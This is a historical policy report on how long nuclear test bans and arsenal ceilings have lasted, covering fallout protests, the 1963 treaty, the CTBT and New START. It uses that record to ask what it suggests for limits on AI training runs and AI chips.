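# How Long Nuclear Test Bans and Arsenal Ceilings Last, and What That Suggests for Limits on AI Training and AI Chips

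## Test bans, arsenal ceilings and three ways to measure whether they last

Nuclear arms control agreements limit what states do with nuclear weapons or how many they keep. The first treaty on testing dates from 1963, and the first limits on the American and Soviet arsenals date from 1972. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have carried out no acknowledged nuclear explosion since 1996, although the treaty that would forbid all such explosions, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), has never entered into force. Several treaties that capped American and Russian weapons did enter into force, but all have ended. The last, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. One explanation for the difference is that a ban on an activity is easier to sustain than a limit on how many weapons a state may have. Another is that each treaty's fate depended on the political circumstances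 it faced.

### What a nuclear test is for

A nuclear test is a controlled explosion that lets engineers measure how a device performs, including its yield, the energy it releases. Yield is usually measured in kilotons, each equal to the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT. *Testing in the 21st Century* (2025), a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, says states have tested to find out whether a new warhead design works, to measure heat and radiation, to check the condition of older weapons, and to send a political signal.

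The United States conducted most of its nuclear tests to develop new warhead designs. Nearly every US weapon system received its own custom-made warhead, and developing one required test explosions. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, the United States never exploded weapons to build statistical confidence in the reliability of its stockpile. It did test to confirm particular safety or yield faults in weapons already in service, and to certify the repairs. A halt in testing therefore constrains a state that wants new kinds of warhead more than one that is content with its existing designs.

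A test can also be a signal to an audience abroad, in which case the measurements hardly matter. Darya Dolzikova, a proliferation researcher quoted in RUSI's *Nuclear Weapons*, separates "the science and the signalling". A single explosion can serve both purposes. Horschig (2025) describes North Korea's tests as a way to verify and improve its weapons and also as a demonstration. Preparation time also depends on the purpose. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is Nuclear Testing?* cites official estimates that the United States would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a test that yields useful data on an existing warhead, and as much as five years for tests aimed at new capabilities.

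A ban also has to define what counts as a nuclear explosion. In a warhead, neutrons from one splitting atom split further atoms, and the reaction becomes supercritical when each round of splitting sets off a larger one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the CTBT's zero-yield standard forbids any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small the energy released. Subcritical experiments, in which the nuclear material never reaches that state, remain legal. The United States has carried out 34 of them since 1992, when it began a moratorium on explosive tests, a halt that a state announces for itself and can end without breaking a treaty.

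### Warheads, delivery vehicles and deployment

The warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes, and the delivery vehicle carries it to the target. Long-range, or "strategic", delivery vehicles are land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. A launcher is the silo, tube or vehicle from which a missile is fired. A deployed warhead is on a missile that is ready for use, while many other warheads are in storage.

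A treaty's counting rules settle which objects count toward a limit and how many units each one represents. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, but it counted a bomber as one warhead even though a bomber could carry 16 to 20. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it did so because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. The 1,550 figure was therefore not the number of warheads that either country owned. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States has up to 800 weapons available for its bombers, hundreds of them at the bomber bases, where crews could load them within days or weeks.

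Negotiators have changed what treaties count as well as how many they allow. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile silos and submarine launch tubes but not warheads. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means, and a silo is far easier to see from orbit than the warheads inside a missile. START I, signed in 1991, assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile. New START counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each missile, the shells that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere, which required on-site inspections.

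### Event bans and ceilings

An event ban is a rule against doing something, and the 1963 treaty is the model. Its text, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, forbids each party to set off nuclear explosions, whether or not they are weapon tests, in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Underground explosions stayed legal as long as their radioactive debris did not cross the state's borders. An event ban may also apply only above a certain size. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 forbids underground tests of more than 150 kilotons, so the parties have to measure an explosion as well as detect it.

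A ceiling limits how much of something a state may hold or deploy. The state must stay under that limit for as long as the ceiling applies, and it may have to destroy some of what it already has. Someone must also count what each side has, under rules that both sides accept.

Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* separates treaties that limit quantities from prohibitions on making and stockpiling a weapon. Numerically, though, a total ban on possession is a ceiling of zero, and the negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went from higher ceilings to zero. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the Soviet Union first proposed 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft per side. In late 1985 the United States proposed 140 launchers per side in Europe. At Reykjavik in October 1986 the two leaders agreed on missiles carrying no more than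 100 warheads per side worldwide, and in July 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev accepted zero, for shorter-range missiles as well. The units changed between proposals, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Not every source would call zero a ceiling. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty* calls it the first treaty to reduce nuclear arms "instead of creating an arms ceiling", which reserves the word for limits that leave a permitted stock.

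A ceiling of zero works like a test ban. One forbidden missile is a violation, just as one forbidden explosion is, and nobody needs to establish whether a state has 1,540 or 1,560 of anything. The INF Treaty also banned flight-testing the missiles it abolished. Parties can still dispute which weapons a ban covers. The treaty applied to ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and a party could argue about whether a given missile fell within those limits.

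Limits on artificial intelligence could take either form. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model from data. A training-run cap would forbid runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). That is an event ban with a threshold, closer to the 1974 treaty than to the CTBT. A hardware ceiling would limit the AI chips or computing capacity that a state or company may hold. It would have to be well above zero because, as Lamberth and Scharre stress, AI is a general-purpose technology with countless civilian uses. The question is how long either rule would last, and whether the nuclear record gives any reason to expect one to outlast the other.

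### Three measures of durability

The simplest measure of a rule's durability is how long its legal text stays in force, from entry into force to expiry or withdrawal. This measure is exact, but it partly reflects the term the drafters chose. SALT I was to run for five years, and SALT II, according to the Russian news agency TASS, until the end of 1985. New START lasted as long as its text allowed, which was ten years plus one five-year extension. The INF Treaty had unlimited duration, as the 1963 treaty still does, but this means only that the treaty continues until somebody acts to end it. A party could leave the INF Treaty on six months' notice and can leave the 1963 treaty on three months' notice.

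A separate measure is how long states actually stay within the limit, whether or not a treaty binds them. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from historical cases that an agreement's legal status "seems to have little impact on its ultimate success", and that states comply mainly because they fear a rival would answer a violation in kind. This is a judgement from selected examples rather than a statistical finding, but it is reason enough to look at behaviour as well as the treaty text. The end of restraint is harder to date than the end of a treaty, because a government may cheat in secret or by very little. For example, the US State Department thought that Russia might have exceeded New START's warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, and whether restraint ended then is a matter of judgement. If a halt is still going on, we know only its minimum length.

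Long compliance can also mean that nobody wanted to do the forbidden thing. American forces were already below the limits of SALT II, for example, so the United States could have increased them and still complied (Arms Control Association). Another measure is therefore whether a rule survives a serious challenge, a moment when a party has a strong reason to break the rule or announces that it may. Such a challenge can come from a rival's violation, a war or a test by a state outside the agreement. In late 2025, the United States and Russia both threatened to resume nuclear testing (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at*). Eleven months after President Trump's announcement, the United States had not done so, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which counts as survival,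 though not yet for long. Survival after a challenge comes closest to what people mean by a durable rule, but it is also the least objective measure, because serious challenges are few and surviving a threat that nobody intends to carry out proves little.

SALT I shows how the measures can give different results. Its text came into force on 3 October 1972 and was due to expire on 3 October 1977. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* records that on 23 September 1977 the United States announced it would keep observing the limits while talks on a successor continued, provided the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union made a similar announcement two days later, so the limits were observed for longer than the text was due to last. The episode is weak evidence of survival, because both governments chose to keep the limits and the expiry put them under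 little strain.

### The agreements and their dates

Two event bans and seven ceilings make up most of the record. Most of the dates for the American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties come from the Arms Control Association. Bush's *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2002) confirms the day that treaty ended, and the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance* gives the day Russia abandoned START II. The count of parties to the 1963 treaty comes from the Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*.

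| Agreement and year of signature | Parties | Object limited | Entry into force | End | Manner of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 125 states (May 2026) | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | 10 October 1963 | None | Still in force |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | US, Soviet Union | ICBM silos and SLBM launch tubes: 1,764 (US), 2,568 (Soviet Union) | 3 October 1972 | 3 October 1977 | Expiry |
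| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | US, Soviet Union (later Russia) | Missile-defence interceptors: 200 each, later 100 | 3 October 1972 | 13 June 2002 | US withdrawal |
| SALT II, 1979 | US, Soviet Union (signatories) | Strategic delivery vehicles: 2,400, then 2,250 each | Never | Not applicable | Never ratified by the US |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | US, Soviet Union (later Russia and other successor states) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km: zero | 1 June 1988 | 2 August 2019 | US withdrawal |
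| START I, 1991 | US, Soviet Union (later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine) | 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads each | 5 December 1994 | 5 December 2009 | Expiry |
| START II, 1993 | US, Russia (signatories) | 3,000 to 3,500 deployed warheads each; no multiple-warhead land-based missiles | Never | Not applicable | Russia declared itself no longer bound, 14 June 2002 |
| CTBT, 1996 | 188 signatories, 179 ratifications (September 2026) | All nuclear explosions | Never | Not applicable | Still awaiting required ratifications |
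| New START, 2010 | US, Russia | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed delivery vehicles and 800 launchers and bombers each | 5 February 2011 | 5 February 2026 | Expiry |

The CTBT has not taken effect because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The Congressional Research Service counted 35 that had done so as of August 2025. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and Russia had revoked its ratification in 2023.

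The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which entered into force in 2003, set a further ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads. This limit was to take effect and expire on the same day, 31 December 2012, but New START replaced the treaty almost two years before that, so the limit never applied.

No treaty in force capped American and Soviet strategic offensive weapons between October 1977, when SALT I lapsed, and December 1994, when START I took effect. For part of that time the two governments kept to SALT I and SALT II by mutual pledge, until President Reagan renounced SALT II as a guide to American decisions in May 1986. The ABM Treaty bound them throughout, but it capped defensive interceptors, not offensive weapons. This gap complicates a common description of New START's end, such as the Federation of American Scientists' statement in February 2026 that, for the first time since 1972, there was "no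 treaty-bound cap on strategic nuclear weapons".

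## Fallout, protest and the first test bans, 1954 to 1963

Nuclear testing became a public issue because of fallout, the radioactive debris that an explosion throws into the air and that later settles or comes down with rain. On 1 March 1954, local time, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, put its yield at 15 megatons rather than the 8 the testers had expected. A military analysis that May concluded that such a bomb contaminated about 5,000 square miles (13,000 square kilometres) at levels dangerous to human life. The fallout reached inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to the death of one of the boat's crew.

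Within weeks the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. President Eisenhower saw that testing was hurting the United States diplomatically, and told the National Security Council in May 1954, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." American public support for a test ban rose from 20 per cent in 1954 to 63 per cent in 1957, and more than 9,000 scientists signed a petition that the chemist Linus Pauling organised. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, denied that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies raised doubts.

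### Strontium-90 in milk and teeth

Much of the concern centred on strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs much as it does calcium. It fell on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children who drank the milk built the strontium into their growing bones, where it can cause cancer. In 1957 and 1958, St. Louis, Missouri, had the highest levels of strontium-90 in its milk of ten American cities that the Public Health Service monitored. Residents and scientists there formed a Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, which began asking families for baby teeth in December 1958.

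Researchers collected baby teeth, which every child sheds, because they could not take bone samples from thousands of healthy children. A baby tooth forms before birth and in infancy, so the strontium-90 in a tooth that fell out in 1959 showed roughly how much had been in the diet in the early 1950s. Parents reported where the mother had lived during pregnancy, where the child had lived as an infant, and whether the child drank breast milk or formula. The staff sorted the teeth by type, crushed them and measured their radioactivity. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the laboratory shielded its Geiger counter with steel plates from the hull of a First World War battleship.

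The organisers hoped for 50,000 teeth a year. They catalogued almost 15,000 in the first year and had almost 300,000 when the survey ended in 1970, according to the Becker Medical Library at Washington University in St. Louis. The survey's director, the physician Louise Reiss, published *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* in *Science* in November 1961. It drew on 20,439 teeth from 1959 and 1960. Teeth and bones that grew in the same conditions took up strontium and calcium in the same ratio, so researchers could measure teeth instead of bone. The average strontium-90 level rose from about 0.17 picocuries (a unit of radioactivity) per gram of calcium for children born in 1951 to about 0.57 for those born in 1954.

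Later results were more dramatic. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. The Becker Medical Library reports a hundredfold rise between children born in 1945 and those born in 1965. Both comparisons start from a level near zero, so they show how closely the contamination followed the testing but are weak evidence of how dangerous it was. The survey measured exposure, not illness. A 2001 government study tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

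The evidence is mixed on whether the baby teeth persuaded President Kennedy to sign the 1963 treaty, as popular accounts claim. The physician Eric Reiss presented the results to the Senate in support of the treaty. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to its published records on arms control, describes a National Security Council meeting in April 1962 at which everyone except Kennedy seemed to think that radiation in milk was "no real problem". At the same meeting Kennedy still approved a series of atmospheric tests that lasted until November, though he asked for as little time as possible between the announcement and the first explosion, to limit publicity.

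### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Public pressure had already helped to produce one halt in testing, which lasted less than three years. Every arsenal ceiling that took effect from 1972 onwards lasted longer. The halt is the best evidence against the idea that event bans are inherently durable.

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The United States was about to begin its own series. Eisenhower went ahead with it and had the Atomic Energy Commission add extra tests in case a pause followed, according to *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study for the American research organisation CNA. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one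 kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same.

All three then hurried to test before the halt. The world total for 1958 was 116 explosions, more than twice that of 1957. The Soviet Union set off two of these on 1 and 3 November, after the halt should have begun, and Eisenhower chose to overlook them.

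The three governments had each announced their own halt without signing an agreement, and the terms soon differed. In August 1959 the United States extended its pledge to the end of the year, while the Soviet Union promised not to test as long as the Western powers did not. When the American pledge ran out, Eisenhower declared the United States free to test but continued the halt. The governments also had not agreed on what counted as a test. McDonnell notes that in October 1959 Eisenhower approved experiments with a nuclear yield of less than one pound of TNT.

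Negotiations for a permanent ban ran alongside the moratorium and soon stalled over verification. Data from the last American tests of 1958 suggested that monitors could reliably detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons, four times the earlier figure, so the United States wanted more inspections on Soviet soil. This reassessment was largely a mistake because, as Burr and Montford explain, Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that the error took years to discover. Even so, by the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty, with a further moratorium on small underground tests. Khrushchev wanted that moratorium to last four or five years and Eisenhower two. They planned to settle this at a summit in Paris in May, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American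 U-2 spy plane and the summit collapsed.

Kennedy took office in January 1961 under pressure to resume testing from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. In June he met Khrushchev in Vienna, where Khrushchev threatened Western access to Berlin and refused to allow more than three inspections a year. Kennedy later told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the negotiations so that the Soviets would seem to blame. On 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and two days later it did. The United States followed with an underground test on 15 September. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had set off 59 explosions, 58 of them in the atmosphere. A programme of that size takes more than two days to prepare, so Soviet engineers were almost certainly getting ready while the moratorium still held.

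McDonnell attributes the collapse to three changes. American officials came to believe that cheating would be easy to hide, they grew more worried about falling behind if the Soviets did cheat, and leaders on both sides shifted their focus from a lasting ban to the short-term contest over blame. Verification was "arguably most important" in this account. It explains very well why the talks produced no treaty, but less convincingly why the Soviet Union resumed testing, since the Soviet government had opposed intrusive inspection all along. There is also no good evidence that anyone had cheated on a scale that mattered. In April 1961 American intelligence agencies judged secret Soviet tests unlikely, because exposure would have done Moscow too much political damage.

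The balance of weapons seems to explain the Soviet decision better. In March 1958, American government scientists had predicted that by the end of the year the United States would be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon. A halt preserved that lead. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet negotiator, later said that the Soviet Union resumed testing because it could not let the United States keep its advantage. Tsarapkin had a motive to blame the Americans, but his explanation fits what they believed at the time. Khrushchev was also under pressure from the Soviet military, and the Berlin crisis had already damaged the relations that new tests might have harmed.

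Besides inspectors, the moratorium lacked a common text, a definition of a test and a notice period. Weapons designers had no simulations that could replace explosions. Most importantly, one of the two main participants thought it was behind and wanted better warheads. The moratorium survived the first French tests, three in 1960 and more in 1961, so a test by an outsider was not enough to end it.

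### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

Explosions in the air or under water can be detected from far away. Underground explosions were harder to identify, because their seismic waves could resemble those of a small earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious events, but the Soviet Union regarded such visits as a cover for spying.

The dispute was over how many inspections there would be each year. For some time the United States asked for 20, a figure Burr and Montford trace to a plan to sample 20 per cent of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union countered with three in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Khrushchev revived it in December 1962, apparently through a misunderstanding. The Soviets believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had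 offered to accept two to four inspections, but Dean insisted he had mentioned eight to ten, in informal conversations without an interpreter. In February 1963 the United States lowered its figure to seven, and Kennedy was prepared to consider six or even five.

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that neither inspection quota, three or seven, came from seismology, and that each reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. No quota could give certainty. American officials hoped to make the risk of exposure high enough to deter cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system. Some observers at the time thought the American demand excessive. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* (March 1963) reported the official view that the Soviets could hide underground tests below five kilotons, but suggested that advances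 in seismology had made on-site inspection unnecessary.

The two governments also disagreed about procedures and, underlying that, about the purpose of inspections. Eisenhower had valued them partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev feared the same thing, and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A compromise on five visits would not have resolved this conflict. Kennedy would also have needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, probably against the advice of the Joint Chiefs.

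After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted an agreement of some kind. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, and on the first day Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, the American envoy Averell Harriman saw no use in arguing. He and his British counterpart said they would accept, as a first step, a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with no inspections. The United States had proposed versions of this since 1959. The negotiators initialled a text after ten days, and the Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

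The treaty banned the tests that spread the most fallout and were easiest for other states to detect, but it let weapons development continue. The Joint Chiefs had argued in April that American superiority required tests "in all environments", but they accepted the treaty once the White House agreed to their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. By August 1963 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were preparing larger underground tests.

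### Less fallout, more tests

Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute) gives yearly counts for each country. The totals for the treaty's three original parties show how completely testing moved underground. The atmospheric column includes a few underwater explosions.

| Year | Atmospheric tests (US, Soviet Union, Britain) | Underground tests (US, Soviet Union, Britain) |
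|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 50 | 5 |
| 1958 | 101 | 15 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 58 | 11 |
| 1962 | 117 | 60 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 |
| 1964 | 0 | 56 |
| 1965 | 0 | 53 |
| 1966 | 0 | 66 |
| 1967 | 0 | 59 |
| 1968 | 0 | 73 |

The treaty did not slow the three countries' testing programmes. They averaged about 36 tests a year from 1951 to 1958, nearly all above ground, and about 59 a year from 1964 to 1971, all underground. Without the rush of 1958, the earlier average would be only 25. The number of explosions is an imperfect measure of weapons development, however, since one test may yield far more information than another.

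The Partial Test Ban Treaty did succeed as a public health measure. France and China refused to sign and carried out another 69 atmospheric tests between them, the last in China in 1980, but the largest sources of fallout had stopped. The mass movement against testing faded after 1963 as well, since tests deep under Nevada put no strontium in milk unless something went wrong.

The 1963 treaty has lasted well by all three measures of durability. Its text is still in force, and none of its three original parties has openly broken it. But it put little constraint on them, because a government that wanted a new warhead could still test it underground, at greater expense. The treaty therefore never came under the kind of pressure that ended the moratorium in 1961.

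### Public pressure after 1963

Pressure could still push a government to move its tests underground, as the French case shows. France set off nine atmospheric explosions in the Pacific in 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing it at the International Court of Justice, and none after that. Underground tests proved harder to end. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* records a unilateral Soviet moratorium from August 1985 to February 1987. The United States did not join, and tested 14 times in 1986. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987 and carried out 23 tests that year.

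In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from an underground test at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. The Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov, then a candidate for the new Soviet parliament, went on television to call for a protest meeting. The resulting movement called itself Nevada-Semipalatinsk, in solidarity with protesters at the American site, and collected more than a million signatures. Soviet tests fell from 16 in 1988 to seven in 1989. The last test at Semipalatinsk took place in October 1989, and the last Soviet test took place a year later on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Nursultan Nazarbayev, the president of Kazakhstan, closed Semipalatinsk on 29 August 1991.

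This is probably the strongest case for the power of protest, because a nuclear state lost its main test site to a popular movement. But the movement was unusually lucky in its timing and would have had little chance in 1979. Gorbachev had recently allowed contested elections and open criticism, and Nazarbayev signed the closure order days after a failed coup in Moscow, when the central government could hardly resist.

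In the United States the decisive pressure came through Congress. Moscow had begun a new moratorium in October 1991 and France one in April 1992. Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell then attached a testing halt to a spending bill. President George H. W. Bush opposed the restriction but signed the bill on 2 October 1992. The law stopped all tests until July 1993, allowed at most 15 between then and September 1996, mainly to check safety and reliability, and banned testing after that unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993, so the United States never carried out any of the 15 permitted tests. Britain had to stop too, because it had tested only in Nevada since 1962. India's tests in 1998 met the law's condition for lifting the ban, and since then the American halt has depended on presidential policy and on Congress's control of funding.

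France ended its own pause in June 1995, when President Jacques Chirac announced a final series of up to eight underground tests in the Pacific. Consumers in several countries boycotted French wine, New Zealand and Chile recalled their ambassadors, and rioters in Tahiti set fire to the airport terminal. In August 1995, during the protests, France also endorsed the zero-yield standard for the CTBT. It still conducted five tests in 1995 and a sixth in January 1996, after which Chirac declared the series complete. France later dismantled the site.

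### Protest or declining value

The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, that popular protest forced governments into restraint they would not otherwise have shown. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), which is mainly about why states have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald partly credits antinuclear movements with making such use unacceptable. Her argument applies less directly to testing, since governments kept testing for decades after they stopped treating the bomb as an ordinary weapon. The opposing view is that leaders gave up tests once they had little left to gain from them, and that protest merely let them present the decision as a concession.

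The records of 1958 support Wittner's account. Eisenhower's defence advisers told him that a halt would be a military disadvantage that only larger political benefits could justify, and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, warned of the "moral isolation" of the United States. Eisenhower chose the halt and accepted the military risk, partly because of public opinion. Three years later, similar public opinion did not stop Khrushchev from resuming tests in the atmosphere, where they produced the most fallout and were visible to the whole world.

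A loss of value explains the 1963 ban fairly well, since underground tests could serve most of the same purposes as atmospheric ones. It explains the 1992 halt less well, because the Bush administration still wanted to test. The people who ran the programme still saw value in testing, but Congress valued a halt more. That judgement was easier to accept once the Cold War had ended and the United States was no longer developing new warheads. The explanation is also circular if the only evidence that tests had lost their value is that a government stopped them.

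Protest seems to have mattered most when it made testing politically harder for a government that could do without the tests, either because it had another way to test or because it no longer urgently wanted new weapons. China is hard to fit into Wittner's account. It had no independent antinuclear movement at home, tested four times in 1995 and 1996 despite objections from abroad, and stopped in July 1996, six months after France.

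## The halt in major-power testing and the simulation programme that replaced it

China's test in July 1996 was the last acknowledged nuclear test by any of the five major powers. By then Moscow had gone almost six years without testing, Britain almost five and the United States almost four. The totals below come from the Arms Control Association's December 2025 paper, *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*.

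| State | Last test | Atmospheric tests | Underground tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | September 1992 | 215 | 815 | 1,030 |
| Soviet Union | October 1990 | 219 | 496 | 715 |
| France | January 1996 | 50 | 160 | 210 |
| Britain | November 1991 | 21 | 24 | 45 |
| China | July 1996 | 23 | 22 | 45 |

The American government's total is 1,054 because it includes 24 joint tests with Britain that the table lists as British. India, Pakistan and North Korea have set off another 11 explosions, the latest in North Korea on 3 September 2017. On 14 January 2026, the time since that test became the longest the world had gone without a nuclear explosion since the first one in 1945 (Spaulding 2026, *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*).

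### How one state can block the treaty

Under Article I of the CTBT, a party must not carry out any nuclear explosion, must prevent explosions anywhere under its control, and must not encourage or take part in anyone else's. *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reproduces the text. The text does not define an explosion, so the zero-yield standard rests on an understanding among the main negotiating states. The treaty has no end date. According to the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026), a party may leave on six months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

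These rules have not taken effect because Article XIV requires all 44 states on a list to ratify the treaty first. The 44 are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Several governments wanted this requirement because they did not want to give up testing for good while a potential nuclear power stayed outside the treaty, but it lets any one of the 44 block the treaty. India opposed the draft at the negotiating conference in Geneva, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3 in September 1996. India is still on the list, so the treaty cannot take effect unless India ratifies it.

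Nine of the 44 ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force are still missing. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* entry in the Dutch government's treaty database records that Tonga signed and ratified on 7 July 2026, but Tonga is not one of the 44 required states. Conferences to speed up ratification have met roughly every two years since 1999, and even the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, thinks they have become a formality.

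The United States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature, but the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999. The vote was 48 for and 51 against, with one senator voting "present", according to the Congressional Research Service. Approval required 67 votes. Opponents doubted that the country could maintain its warheads without tests, and that an unfinished monitoring network would detect cheating. Since then Democratic presidents have supported ratification and Republican presidents have not, but every administration up to 2025 kept the moratorium on testing. Russia gave the American failure to ratify as its reason for revoking its own 2000 ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

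### Monitoring and legal duties before entry into force

Much of the treaty's verification system already works, even though the treaty has not entered into force. The CTBTO (2026), the body in Vienna preparing for entry into force, has nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. It runs a monitoring network that will have 337 facilities, over 90 per cent of which already operate. Seismic stations detect shock waves in the ground, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Other stations sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. Within hours of a suspicious event, every signatory receives an estimate of its time, place, depth and size. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

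The United States helps pay for this system although it has not ratified the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016) records a request of $33 million for the 2016 fiscal year. No signatory can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. The lack of inspections hardly matters for large explosions but matters a great deal for very small ones, such as the secret tests the United States has accused Russia and China of conducting.

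Signatories also have a legal duty, though it is weaker than the treaty itself. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat its "object and purpose". In 2016 the five major powers jointly stated that a nuclear test would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT. The duty ends if a state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The first Trump administration came close to this in 2018, when it announced that it would not seek ratification but did not withdraw the American signature. The United States could end the duty with a letter, as it did in 2002 for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. A full party to the CTBT could withdraw only by giving six months' notice and a reason.

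For states that have ratified, the convention adds the condition that entry into force is not "unduly delayed". A government looking for an excuse to test could argue that thirty years is an undue delay. The law therefore makes a test politically harder, but it is probably not what holds the five powers back.

### The bargain of 1995

In 1993 President Clinton ordered a plan for maintaining American warheads without nuclear explosions. This became stockpile stewardship, the programme of simulation, laboratory experiments and inspection that has replaced testing. But the government had not yet decided to give up all tests. An official at a White House (1995) briefing said that for 18 months the United States had wanted the test-ban treaty to allow "hydronuclear" tests, which release very little nuclear energy, and that France had wanted a higher limit. The Pentagon asked for explosions equivalent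 to up to 500 tonnes of TNT, according to The Independent.

On 11 August 1995 Clinton overruled the Pentagon and promised to negotiate "a true zero yield" ban (White House, *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, 1995). He could do this partly because of an assurance from the weapons laboratories. The White House's *Statement by the President on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* records that their directors had told him they could maintain the deterrent through stewardship. Two of the three laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design the nuclear parts of warheads, and the third, Sandia, designs most of the rest. They lost nuclear testing, their most important experiment, but received new machines and a long-term mission. O'Leary (1995), in *Statement from Secretary Hazel R. O'Leary on President Clinton's Announcement*, promised that the programme would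 sustain their scientists, engineers and facilities.

This was only a political bargain, since the laboratories signed nothing and could not veto the decision. But if their directors had told Congress that warheads would become unreliable, Clinton would have found a permanent halt much harder to defend.

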